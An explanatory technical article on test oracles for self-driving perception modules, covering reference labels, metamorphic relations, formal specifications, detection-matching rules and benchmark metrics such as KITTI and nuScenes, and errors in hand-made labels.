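# Test oracles for perception modules: reference labels, metamorphic relations and formal specifications

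## What a test oracle is and why perception lacks a complete one

A test oracle is the mechanism that decides whether a system's output for a test input is correct. A perception module is the part of an autonomous machine, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot, that turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects. Nobody has a complete oracle for a perception module, because nobody can write down the right object list for every image a camera might take. Testers instead prepare the right list in advance for particular recordings, check that the module's outputs for related inputs agree as they should, or write rules in formal logic that the output must obey over time. Most of the research on these methods comes from automated driving.

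### What goes in and what comes out

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2022) divides a typical driving system into four modules. Sensing collects the data, perception identifies what is on the road, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. If perception misses a pedestrian, planning cannot account for that pedestrian, and the error carries through to control. Some designs merge perception, planning and control into one neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands, so they produce no object list for an oracle to check.

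The open-source driving system Autoware feeds its perception module camera images, radar detections and a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a LiDAR (laser scanner) returns in one sweep. For each object the module outputs, Autoware records an identifier, the probability that the object exists, and a class: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian or unknown. The Autoware Foundation's documented interface also includes a confidence for the class and the object's position, speed, predicted path and shape. One entry might be "pedestrian, confidence 0.87, fourteen metres ahead, track 31".

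A car needs the track identifier to match a pedestrian in one frame to the same pedestrian in the previous frame. Public benchmarks treat this matching as a separate task from detection. Waymo's *3D Detection* challenge requires upright 3D boxes around the objects at a single moment, while its *3D Tracking* challenge takes a sequence and also requires matching the boxes across frames. The output can omit an object, invent one, misclassify or misplace one, or swap two identifiers, and a complete oracle would have to catch all of these errors.

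### The oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides every test into four parts: an input, the program, its output and the oracle. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, the function returns false. To check that result, the oracle needs information establishing that 1900 was not a leap year, which is easy to supply here because the calendar rule fits in two sentences.

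*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. In a 1981 passage that Michael Bolton reproduces on his testing blog, DevelopSense, Howden wrote that testing depends on "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness", such as tables, hand-calculated values or simulated results.

Elaine Weyuker argued in 1980 that a complete test oracle seldom exists or is seldom practical to obtain, and that testers rely on partial ones, as Cem Kaner recounts in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. For example, someone who cannot multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in their head can still reject 7,000,000 as the answer.

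Barr and colleagues use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of distinguishing a system's desired behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be wrong. They formally define an oracle as a partial function from test activity (what the tester does to the system and then observes) to true or false. Because the function is partial, it is undefined for some test activity, so the oracle gives no verdict in those cases.

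### Why nobody can write the full answer key

Consider a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255. That makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the count of possible images is

256^3072 = 2^24576 ≈ 10^7398.

Checking a million images a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 10^23 images. The number of possible images from a real camera is far larger. Images in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, measure 1600 by 900 pixels, according to the documentation of MMDetection3D, a software library for 3D object detection. With three color values per pixel, each image contains 4.32 million numbers, and the count of possible images has more than ten million digits.

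The size of the input space alone does not explain why perception lacks a complete oracle. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, yet a tester can check its output for any of them using the rules of arithmetic. No comparable rule maps pixel values to "pedestrian". The pixel values for the same person change with pose, clothing and lighting. Engineers train neural networks on examples because they cannot write such a rule down. A complete rule would itself be a perfect perception module.

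Some images also have no agreed right answer, and more computing power would not change that. Nearly all of the 10^7398 small images are coloured noise, but ordinary street photographs can be ambiguous too. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners from six companies and four research organisations about the instructions that human labellers follow. One quality expert told them that "images are inherently ambiguous", and vague instructions left labellers unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Looking at the photograph cannot settle that question, so somebody has to set a convention, and the "right" object list then depends on it.

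### Three substitutes

Tang and colleagues collected 181 papers on testing driving systems up to mid-2022 and found that perception testers used ground-truth labelling, metamorphic testing and formal specifications.

Ground truth, or reference labels, means an object list that the tester takes as correct for a recording. In the simplest case, a person draws a box around each car in an image, and a program compares those boxes with the module's. Detectors don't reproduce hand-drawn boxes to the pixel, so the comparison needs a tolerance, commonly a minimum overlap between the two boxes. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing the individual modules of a driving system, instead takes the true boxes from the simulator that generated the scene, so no one has to label them by hand.

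Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, lets a tester find errors in a program without knowing the correct output. Tang and colleagues explain it with a program f that should compute the sine function. A tester who has no table of sines can still use the identity sin(x) = sin(π − x), by running the program on x and on π − x and comparing the outputs. A property that links outputs in this way is called a metamorphic relation. For x = 1.234, the second input is about 1.9076. If the program returns 0.9438 for one and 0.9521 for the other, at least one answer is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

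For a camera, a metamorphic relation might be that the module should still find a car in an image after the car's colour is changed. Other relations require the output to change. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) deals with cars that share their sensor data. Its method inserts or deletes a vehicle in the shared point clouds, and the object list should gain or lose that vehicle and otherwise stay the same.

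A formal specification is a requirement written in a logic with exact meaning, so a program can check it. In Tang and colleagues' example, whenever the module detects a car ahead in one frame, it should detect that car in the next. Testers write such rules in temporal logic, which has operators like "always" and "eventually" for statements about sequences.

These groups overlap. Tang and colleagues point out that the rule about the car ahead closely resembles a metamorphic relation from Ramanagopal and colleagues, under which an object detected in one frame should also be detected in a later one. Writing the rule as a logical formula also lets software build the checking program automatically. The survey recommends both metamorphic relations and specifications for checking a module while the vehicle is driving, on the ground that they concern consecutive frames. That holds for Ramanagopal's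 relation but fits the recoloured-car example poorly, because the vehicle would have to make the recoloured copy itself and run its detector twice.

Researchers still use these methods. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls the oracle problem a major bottleneck, especially where complete labels are missing, and again uses metamorphic relations. In ordinary software testing, large language models are now used to write oracles or act as them. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of this and found that just over half reach a verdict without a specification. They suggest asking what one would cite to defend such an oracle's verdict, and the question applies equally to perception. A reference label rests on an annotator's judgement or the simulator's record of where it put things. The recoloured-car test relies on the fact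 that paint does not turn a car into something else, and the frame-to-frame rule relies on the fact that cars do not vanish.

### What a pass proves

The sine relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, because many wrong programs also satisfy it, including one that returns 7 for every input. A tester can rule out that program by also requiring sin(−x) = −sin(x), but a program that always returns 0 still passes. Requiring sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 rules out that one too. Yet a program that computes sin(3x) by mistake satisfies all three relations at every x, even though it returns −1 instead of 1 at x = π/2. Adding relations can rule out more wrong programs, but a tester rarely knows how many would still pass.

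A detector that returns an empty list for every image is the perception equivalent of a function that always returns 0. It never violates the recolouring relation, since it finds nothing before or after the change. It never violates the rule about the car ahead either, because that rule applies only once the detector has reported a car. A single labelled frame containing a car exposes this detector. The insertion relation does too, because the tester knows that the inserted object should be detected.

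Of the three oracles, only reference labels can establish that an output is correct. If the labels are right and the tolerance is sensible, a pass means that the object list for that frame is right, but it means little for the next frame, which has no labels. Bolton argues that no number of passes proves a program correct, and that an oracle is better understood as a means of recognising a problem. He is surely right about a module as a whole, but a good set of labels for a frame still seems enough to check the output for that frame.

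An oracle can also be wrong. Kaner names its two mistakes the miss, where the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, and the false alarm, where the tester believes it failed although it behaved properly. Barr and colleagues state the same thing formally. They imagine an ideal oracle G that always gives the right verdict, and call a real oracle D sound if everything D accepts, G accepts, and complete if everything G accepts, D accepts:

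- sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a), so D has no missed faults;
- complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a), so D raises no false alarms.

A check of a truly necessary condition is complete, meaning it never fails a correct output, but it is usually unsound because it can pass faulty ones. If the condition turns out not to be necessary, the check can also raise false alarms. For example, a rule that a detected car must appear in the next frame fails a correct output when the car turns into a side street and the detector rightly drops it. Comparison with labels can produce both kinds of error. If an annotator overlooks a distant cyclist whom the detector finds, the comparison counts a correct detection as an error, and if both miss the cyclist, the fault goes unnoticed.

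Some faults affect behavior that the oracle does not check. Kaner, following the tester Doug Hoffman, mentions a program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 4, but takes ten hours. Similarly, a detector that returned perfect boxes two seconds late would pass every comparison with a recording's labels unless the test also measured latency.

These oracle errors are easy to confuse with the detector's own. If a detector reports a pedestrian who is not there, the detector has produced a false positive, and an oracle that passes this output has missed a fault. Oracle errors are also hard to count, because counting them requires the ground truth G, which Barr and colleagues concede is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. In practice, the tester has a person inspect a sample of the oracle's verdicts instead of comparing them with G.

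### What developers reported in 2021

For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers at ten driving companies and collected 100 complete survey responses. The sample is limited, since about 5% of the people contacted replied and 54% of those who gave complete responses worked at research institutes. Still, the study shows how heavily developers relied on labels at the time. They cut road or simulator recordings into short segments, labelled them by hand and called them unit tests. Three interviewees complained that there were too many driving situations to cover and that preparing the recordings took too long.

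In the survey, 68% of respondents rated better labelling tools important or very important, the highest share among the four needs, compared with 63% for finding rare and unexpected situations. Several of the companies sent their labelling to outside firms or crowdsourcing platforms, and label quality remained a concern even for labels made by hand. Two interviewees also described checking, without labels, that the lanes a model detects in one video frame are consistent with those in the next. Frame-to-frame rules are based on the same idea, which is already in use as a plain metric.

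Labelling tools have improved since, but labels still depend on human judgement. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, 2025) identified 18 recurring kinds of annotation error from interviews in late 2024 and early 2025. One is the omission of rare cases, which a verification specialist explained by saying that nobody can write guidelines for unknown scenarios "because they are unknown".

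## Deciding what counts as a correct detection

Even perfect labels are not enough to decide whether a perception module passes, because a detector's boxes almost never coincide exactly with the labels. The tester also has to choose a matching rule that pairs detections with labels. A paired detection is a true positive, an unpaired detection is a false positive, and an unpaired label is a false negative. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) starts from the simplest oracle based on these counts, which fails the module whenever there is a false positive or a false negative. Two testers with the same boxes and labels can therefore reach opposite verdicts if their matching rules differ.

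### Overlap and centre distance

Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how closely two boxes in an image match. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, so it ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For 3D boxes, IoU uses volume instead of area.

If a car's label is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a detection of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Each covers 5,000, so together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, and the IoU is 4,000/6,000 = 0.67. The detection is a true positive at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it is a false positive and the label is a false negative, which makes two errors even though there is only one car and the detector found it.

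For two equal boxes of width w, one of them shifted sideways by s, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s). A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows a shift of up to a third of the width, and a threshold of 0.7 allows about 18%, so narrower objects have a smaller margin in absolute terms. Seen from above, a car 1.8 m wide can be 32 cm off to the side and still pass at 0.7, while a pedestrian 60 cm wide can be only 20 cm off, even at 0.5. Once the pedestrian's box is 60 cm off, the IoU is zero, and it stays zero at any greater distance.

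This was one reason why *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) matched boxes by centre distance, the distance between the two box centres on the ground plane. The other reasons were to separate finding an object from estimating its size and heading, and to compare camera-only detectors, which often misjudge depth, with LiDAR ones. However, a box with the wrong size or heading can still count as correct. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large vehicle's box with the right centre but a heading 30 degrees out, which has an IoU of only 0.27 but counts as a perfect match by centre distance.

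### Pairing detections with labels

In a crowd, a threshold alone does not determine which detection belongs to which label. Most tests use one-to-one matching, which pairs each label with at most one detection and each detection with at most one label. If the module reports the same pedestrian twice, the second report is a false positive. Hoss points out that a tester could also allow many-to-many matches. The duplicate would then pass, and a single box midway between two cyclists would count as detecting both, so the test would not record the missed cyclist.

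Even with one-to-one matching, the order of pairing can change the score. For example, suppose two pedestrians on a kerb have labels at 0 m and 1.5 m and detections at 1.0 m and 2.9 m, and the matching threshold is 2 m. A program that takes the closest pair first matches the detection at 1.0 m to the label at 1.5 m. The remaining detection and label are 2.9 m apart, which is too far to match, so the program counts one true positive, one false positive and one false negative. Pairing the detection at 1.0 m with the label at 0 m, and the detection at 2.9 m with the label at 1.5 m, gives distances of 1.0 m and 1.4 m, and so two true positives.

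The Hungarian algorithm (also called Munkres' algorithm) finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance, which here is the second one. It does so without trying every pairing, of which there are about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty detections and twenty labels. When there are as many labels as detections, the number of steps grows only with the cube of the number of detections.

The tester also has to decide whether a match requires the correct class. In the nuScenes tracking task it does, so a van reported as a truck counts as both a false positive and a false negative. Hoss notes that an oracle could instead count it as a true positive with the wrong class, which would suit a tester who mainly wants to know whether the car would brake.

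### The rules of KITTI and nuScenes

The KITTI driving benchmark scores the overlap of 2D boxes, 3D boxes and boxes seen from above as separate tasks (cvlibs, *Object Detection Evaluation*). The thresholds and exclusions below come from cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, Caesar and colleagues, and Hoss's summary of the nuScenes tracking task.

| | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | IoU | Centre distance on the ground plane |
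| Threshold | 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists | 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, averaged |
| Objects left out | Too small, too hidden or too far out of the picture, with limits that depend on the difficulty level | No LiDAR or radar return, beyond 40 to 50 m depending on class, or a bicycle in a rack |

Both benchmarks summarise the matches as average precision (AP). A detector gives every box a confidence score, and the tester keeps only the boxes above some cut-off. Precision is the share of kept boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of labels that the detector found. A lower cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes and, in nuScenes, over the four matching distances.

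Since a loose distance match says little about the box itself, nuScenes adds five error averages for the matched boxes: position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines them:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))].

In 2019 the LiDAR detector PointPillars had an mAP of 30.5% and the camera-only MonoDIS had 30.4%, but their nuScenes detection scores (NDS) differed more. NDS caps each of five errors at 1, subtracts each from 1, adds the results to five times the mAP, and divides the total by 10. PointPillars' errors were 0.52 for translation, 0.29 for scale, 0.50 for orientation, 0.32 for velocity and 0.37 for attributes. These contribute 3.00 to the total, so its NDS is (1.525 + 3.00)/10 = 45.3%. MonoDIS had a velocity error of 1.55 m/s, which is capped at 1 and so contributes nothing, and its NDS was 38.4%.

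The matching rule can also change which detector ranks highest. Caesar and colleagues scored the same methods with KITTI's overlap rule and with a 2 m centre distance. Under the overlap rule, every method scored zero AP on pedestrians and bicycles, so the methods could not be ranked on those classes. Under centre distance, MonoDIS beat both LiDAR methods on bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser points. *nuScenes* concludes that centre distance is the better rule for ranking cameras alongside LiDAR. That seems right for a leaderboard, though a tester who needs the exact edge of a bicycle may prefer the stricter overlap rule.

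*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses these protocols, scoring its detector by the four distances and leaving out objects without a LiDAR or radar return.

### A truck found only from behind

Suppose a car follows a 16.5 m articulated truck. The detector finds the trailer's back doors and draws a box around the rear 5 m, with the correct width and height. The box lies entirely inside the label, so the IoU is 5/16.5 = 0.30. The truck's centre is 8.25 m from its back doors and the box's centre is 2.5 m from them, an offset of 5.75 m. The detection fails KITTI's IoU threshold of 0.7 and even nuScenes' loosest centre-distance threshold of 4 m. The box therefore counts as a false positive and the truck as a false negative, although the detector located the back of the truck, the part that matters for braking, exactly.

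Hoss uses a truck like this one to show that common thresholds can reject a useful detection. Raising the threshold to 6 m would accept it, but a phantom box in one lane could then match a cyclist the detector missed in the next lane, and the evaluation would count neither error.

Another option is a metric designed with planning in mind, such as the one by Tanaka and colleagues. It rejects a detection whose nearest surface is more than 0.5 m farther away than the label's. The truck passes this check with an error of zero. But the metric also averages the displacement of the box's four corners as seen from above. The rear corners are exact and the front ones are 11.5 m out, so the average is again 5.75 m. The loosest threshold is 2 m, so this metric rejects the truck too.

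*Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) requires that a predicted box cover the object as seen from the car and lie no farther away than the object. For a car directly behind the truck, the 5 m box meets both conditions, because the truck's rear hides the rest of it. From the next lane, the trailer's side is visible and the box no longer covers it. The requirement applies only after each detection has been matched to a label, so it does not replace the matching rule. The paper acknowledges that a detector could easily satisfy the requirement by putting every box right in front of the car, which would never let the car move.

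A tester interested in braking could match long vehicles by their near side and record the missing length as a separate error. The length still matters for overtaking.

### What else the test has to state

The matching threshold is one of sixteen items in Hoss's checklist. He applied the checklist to the nuScenes tracking task and to an earlier test of his own, in which a drone filmed an intersection while a LiDAR scanned it from the sidewalk. He had to write "Not published" for several items in his own test, which suggests that such choices easily go unrecorded.

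The drone and the LiDAR covered different areas. The drone's image covered a rectangle of about 85 by 45 m, while the LiDAR covered a sector 145 degrees wide and about 80 m long. Unless the tester restricts the comparison to the shared area, a pedestrian whom only the LiDAR can observe counts as a false positive, and one whom only the drone can observe counts as a false negative. Such a false negative is unfair if the test is meant to judge the detection software, which never had the data, but useful if the test is meant to show the limits of the sensor.

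Occlusion causes a similar problem inside the shared area. The drone can film a cyclist that a truck hides from the LiDAR. Whether the module should report that cyclist depends on the rest of the system. A tracker might retain a cyclist who was visible a second ago, and radar can sometimes pass beneath a truck, but a planner that already assumes somebody may be hidden there doesn't need the report. Unless the test description says whether the module should report hidden objects, a reader cannot tell whether a false negative is a fault. Labels made from the car's own sensors have the opposite weakness. An object hidden from all of those sensors is missing from both the labels and the detections, so the test never counts it.

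The labelling policy sets which classes to label, how much of an object must be visible, and what the box should include. If the policy skips objects with no laser or radar return, a camera-based module may correctly detect a distant pedestrian that has no label. Unless the test discards that detection, it will count it as a false positive, just as if an annotator had overlooked the pedestrian.

Testers also leave out areas and objects they consider irrelevant, and they have to apply the exclusion to both labels and detections. For years, KITTI's evaluation script removed labels below the minimum height but kept detections below it. In the "easy" category, where the minimum is 40 pixels, it therefore counted detections 25 to 39 pixels high as false positives. The maintainers fixed the script in April 2017. A similar problem arises when a pedestrian is on the boundary of the tested area, with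 the label just inside and the detection just outside. This counts as a false negative under a strict cutoff and a true positive under a tolerant one. Testers can also wrongly exclude an object as irrelevant, such as a pedestrian far from the road who is running towards it.

Labels from a different sensor must be converted into the module's coordinates. A heading error of one degree in that conversion moves an object by 0.9 m at a distance of 50 m and by 1.4 m at 80 m. In the drone test, Hoss matched detections to labels within 1.5 m, so a one-degree error would have used up nearly the whole tolerance at 80 m and caused good detections to be counted as failures, but only at long range. He estimated his actual alignment error at about 0.1 m.

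Time alignment matters just as much for moving objects. A car crossing at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in a tenth of a second. Many tests avoid this problem by comparing detections and reference labels at the moment the sensors recorded the data, but this leaves out the module's computing time. Tanaka and colleagues include it by comparing each detection with the object's position when the detector finishes. On one graphics card, BEVFusion, which combines cameras and LiDAR, beat the LiDAR-only TransFusion-L by 68.4 to 64.3 in ordinary mAP. But BEVFusion took 119 ms against 80 ms, and with the delay included it lost by 49.2 to 53.6. Faster software on the same card cut the times to 20 ms and 9 ms, and BEVFusion led again. A result that includes latency therefore applies to a detector running on particular hardware and software.

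For tracks, the tester must also specify how to treat the beginning and end, and whether one missed frame in the middle counts as an error. The tester can state strict frame-to-frame consistency as a separate requirement in temporal logic.

The confidence cut-off is perhaps the easiest item to forget. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.1. On nuScenes cars, the LiDAR detector CenterPoint produced 40,172 false-positive tracks and BEVFusion produced 3,440. Some of that gap is real, but detectors assign confidences on different scales, so 0.1 may be a stricter cut-off for one than for another. Kaul and colleagues report this limitation and would prefer to compare detectors at equal recall, which requires repeating the matching at each cut-off.

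### Whether some errors should count for more

All the rules so far count a missed object as one error, wherever it is. Kaul and colleagues object that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane then costs a detector as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course. They express the difference as braking. If a car closes at speed v on an object at distance R that keeps a constant speed, and the car reacts after a delay t, the deceleration it needs is

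a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)).

A car travelling at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s, must brake at 7.1 m/s² to stop for an object 10 m ahead, which is emergency braking. For an object 50 m ahead it needs only 1.1 m/s², which passengers would hardly mind. Kaul and colleagues ran three detection pipelines on the public driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 and found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors.

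Planner-centric metrics score a perception module by how much its errors change the vehicle's planned driving. The tester runs a planner once on the labels and once on the detections, then measures how much the two plans differ. An error that leaves the plan unchanged has almost no effect on the score. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a metric of this kind and reported that people without special training agreed with it significantly more often than with existing detection metrics.

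*Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) argues that the results of a planner-based metric depend on which trained planner the tester picks, and that the size of the score is hard to interpret. A tester who sees a bad score must work out what the planner did wrong. The paper's alternative measures how well a detection places the object's boundary relative to the car, and needs no planner.

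The empirical challenge came from Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They ran the same driving system with each of 16 LiDAR detectors on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. They then computed how strongly each metric correlated with the number of collisions and with the simulator's driving score, which combines route progress and infractions.

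| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average gap between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Final gap between the two plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two planner-centric metrics at the bottom of the table predicted driving performance less well than metrics that ignore the planner. Centre-distance matching without NDS's five error terms correlated slightly better with the driving score than overlap matching did (0.82 against 0.80). Weighting objects by their closeness to the car raised AP's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that such weights favour cautious detectors, and cars using these detectors complete less of the route.

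The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. With 16 points, a 95% interval around 0.784 runs from about 0.47 to 0.92, which includes the value for NDS. The 16 detectors were also eight designs, each at two stages of training. Schreier and colleagues used a single planner and say that another might react to different errors. They compared distances between planned paths and did not test the 2020 metric, which compares probability distributions over plans. Still, a planner-centric metric sounds as though it should win easily, and it did not, so people who favor such metrics now need to show that they work better.

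Newer work mostly keeps the idea that some errors matter more than others but drops the planner from the metric. Tanaka and colleagues started from perfect object lists in nuPlan, a benchmark for planners, and moved every object within 20 m by 0.6 m, either away from the car or towards it. The mAP was about 83 in both cases, but the driving score was 0.858 when the objects were too far away and 0.935 when they were too close. Their own metric gave 24.7 for objects that were too far away and 76.6 for objects that were too close. Beyond 20 m, it again fell to 25.0 for objects that were too far away, but the driving score stayed at 0.925, close to the 0.928 for perfect lists, so the metric penalised errors on distant objects too heavily.

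The 0.935 score is also higher than the score for perfect object lists. The planner did better when oncoming objects appeared slightly nearer than they were, because it kept more distance. An oracle that judged object lists by driving results would therefore rate a wrong list above the correct one, which is a good reason to assess detection correctness separately from driving results.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest numbers for safety weighting. Its metric averages NDS with a score for the 2022 requirement that predicted boxes cover the object and lie no farther away than it does. In simulation, this average correlated with collision rate at 0.925, against 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mAP. The safety score alone reached only 0.814, so the gain came from combining it with ordinary accuracy. The group tested its own metric in its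 own simulation, and a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

SparseDrive is a system that learns perception and planning together. When it was trained to give more weight to the near side of each object, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078% across ten training runs, but its NDS also dropped, from 52.4 to 51.5. A tester who looked only at NDS would have picked the version with the higher collision rate.

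Changing the matching rule in this way can also nearly erase one detector's lead over another. Liao and colleagues tested detectors that add roadside sensors to the car's own. With LiDAR and ordinary IoU, the added sensors raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. When the overlap gave more weight to the object's near side, they raised it only from 55.1 to 55.8. With the shared data, the car found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far away.

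The evidence favours judging a perception module pass or fail by a stated matching rule that does not depend on a planner, with a safety-weighted score beside it. The weighted score itself depends on the matching rule. Kaul and colleagues note that under a 2 m threshold, an object that is 2.1 m off counts as missed and can then be assigned a high braking demand, even though a real planner might cope with the error. Their filter for possible collisions also uses no lane information, and about 90% of the missed cars on nuScenes that it rated critical were not in the ego vehicle's path. They recommend using the scores to choose which failures to examine first, not to certify safety. *EPSM* (2025), which scores object and lane detection together, also warns that an offline metric cannot guarantee a safe vehicle.

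## Making reference labels by hand and measuring their errors

A matching rule compares detections with labels, so a wrong label leads to a wrong verdict even if the rule is sensible. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how often that can happen in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They paid crowdworkers to relabel four widely used image datasets and compared the new labels with the old ones. Two of the datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes, and the other two, COCO and Pascal VOC, contain everyday photographs.

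### Points, boxes and votes

The project split the labelling into small tasks that a worker can finish in seconds. A worker first sees one image and one class, say "cyclist", and puts a point on every cyclist. Two more workers then see the same image with the earlier points and add any that are missing. The instructions tell workers to mark an object even if they are unsure, because a later worker can reject a wrong point, but an object that nobody marks usually stays unlabelled.

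Next, a worker saw one point at a time and drew a tight box around the object there. A second worker checked the box and corrected it if necessary. Experts then went through the images, or selected subsets for COCO and Cityscapes, to add missing objects and tighten loose boxes.

At least 11 workers then vote on the class of each box. The interface shows the class from the first step as a suggestion, and the worker can accept it, choose another class or answer "can't solve". The object's soft label is the share of votes for each class. If eight workers choose car and three choose van, the soft label is 0.73 car and 0.27 van, whereas a hard label would just be "car". To compare their labels with the old ones, Penquitt and colleagues kept only the objects for which one class had more than half of the votes, and used that class as the label.

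When eight of 11 workers choose the same class, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.43 to 0.90, so another 11 workers could well have split almost evenly. About half the boxes in KITTI and COCO received 22 votes or more. The second round showed the classes in random order, and boxes that anyone had marked "can't solve" went to a further round.

The process also produces duplicates, for instance when one worker marks a vehicle as a car and another marks it as a van. Experts checked pairs of overlapping boxes, starting with the highest IoU, and decided whether both showed the same object. If so, they kept the better box and pooled the votes. They stopped once duplicates became rare among the pairs they were checking. Automatically merging every strongly overlapping pair would have been quicker, but it would also have merged separate objects, such as a car and the van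 parked behind it.

### Workers tend to accept the suggested class

Suggesting a class speeds up the voting but also influences it. To measure the effect, Penquitt and colleagues took 1,000 random objects from each dataset, or from each group of related classes in COCO, and had 11 workers classify them without a suggestion. On Pascal VOC, the suggested class received 91.5% of the votes on average when workers saw the suggestion and 84.5% when they didn't. On COCO's kitchen objects, the figures were 90.2% and 73.4%. KITTI showed no such bias, with 86.8% and 88.6%. Suggestions presumably sway workers more on cups, bowls and spoons than on trams and pedestrians.

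The correction for Pascal VOC multiplies the suggested class's share of the votes by 0.5 and rescales all the shares to add up to 1. A suggested class with 0.90 of the votes drops to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82, while a unanimous vote stays at 1. This lowered the average share from 91.5% to 87.7%, which removed a little over half of the bias. On kitchen objects, a factor of 0.3 lowered it from 90.2% to 80.6%. These averages include the objects used to tune the factor, so the correction may work slightly less well on new ones.

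Leaving out the suggestion would avoid the bias, but workers then took about twice as long per answer. Measuring the bias on a sample and correcting the rest is a reasonable compromise if the tester measures it separately for each dataset.

### What the old labels had left out

To estimate how many objects each set of labels missed, experts counted every visible object in 600 random images from each dataset, or in all 500 validation images for Cityscapes.

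| | Old labels | New labels | Change | Objects missing from old labels | Objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The figures in the COCO row are not quite consistent. If the share of missing objects fell from 13.1% to 6.1%, the number of labels should have grown by about 8%, not 40%. The experts counted 7.8 objects per image in their sample, while the new labels average 10.3 per image, so the experts probably did not count every item in a heap. COCO's original annotators often drew one box around a group, whereas the new labels have a box for each member. Carrot labels rose from 371 to 2,039 and book labels from 1,161 to 3,218. Whether to label a group as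 one object or many is a matter of policy, and much of COCO's 40% increase comes from changing that policy.

KITTI's 41.5% includes objects that the original annotators left unlabelled on purpose. They had marked parts of many images as "don't care" regions, but the experts counted the objects in those regions as missing.

The new labels also miss objects. On KITTI, 849 old boxes had no counterpart among the new ones, and a manual review found that 594 of them (70%) showed real objects that the new workers had missed. On Pascal VOC, the share was about 95%. Adding the confirmed boxes back lowered the share of missing objects from 6.1% to 3.6% on COCO and from 11.6% to 10.6% on KITTI. Anyone who relabels a dataset should therefore keep the old labels and review the boxes that appear in only one of the two sets.

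### Missing, misplaced and misnamed

Penquitt and colleagues sorted the differences into three kinds of error. They paired old and new boxes one to one at an IoU of at least 0.5. An unpaired new box counts as missing from the old labels if it overlaps every old box by 0.1 or less, and as misaligned if its best overlap is between 0.1 and 0.5. A class error is a pair that overlaps by more than 0.7 but has different classes. The loose setting includes every object whose class received at least half the votes. The strict setting includes only objects whose class received at least 80% of the votes and whose box is at least 40 pixels high.

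| | Missing (loose) | Misaligned (loose) | Wrong class (loose) | Missing (strict) | Misaligned (strict) | Wrong class (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 | 961 | 2,174 | 479 |
| COCO | 16,219 | 7,736 | 254 | 2,685 | 3,497 | 98 |
| Pascal VOC | 3,654 | 2,210 | 52 | 761 | 1,290 | 25 |
| Cityscapes | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 | 2,229 | 1,318 | 56 |

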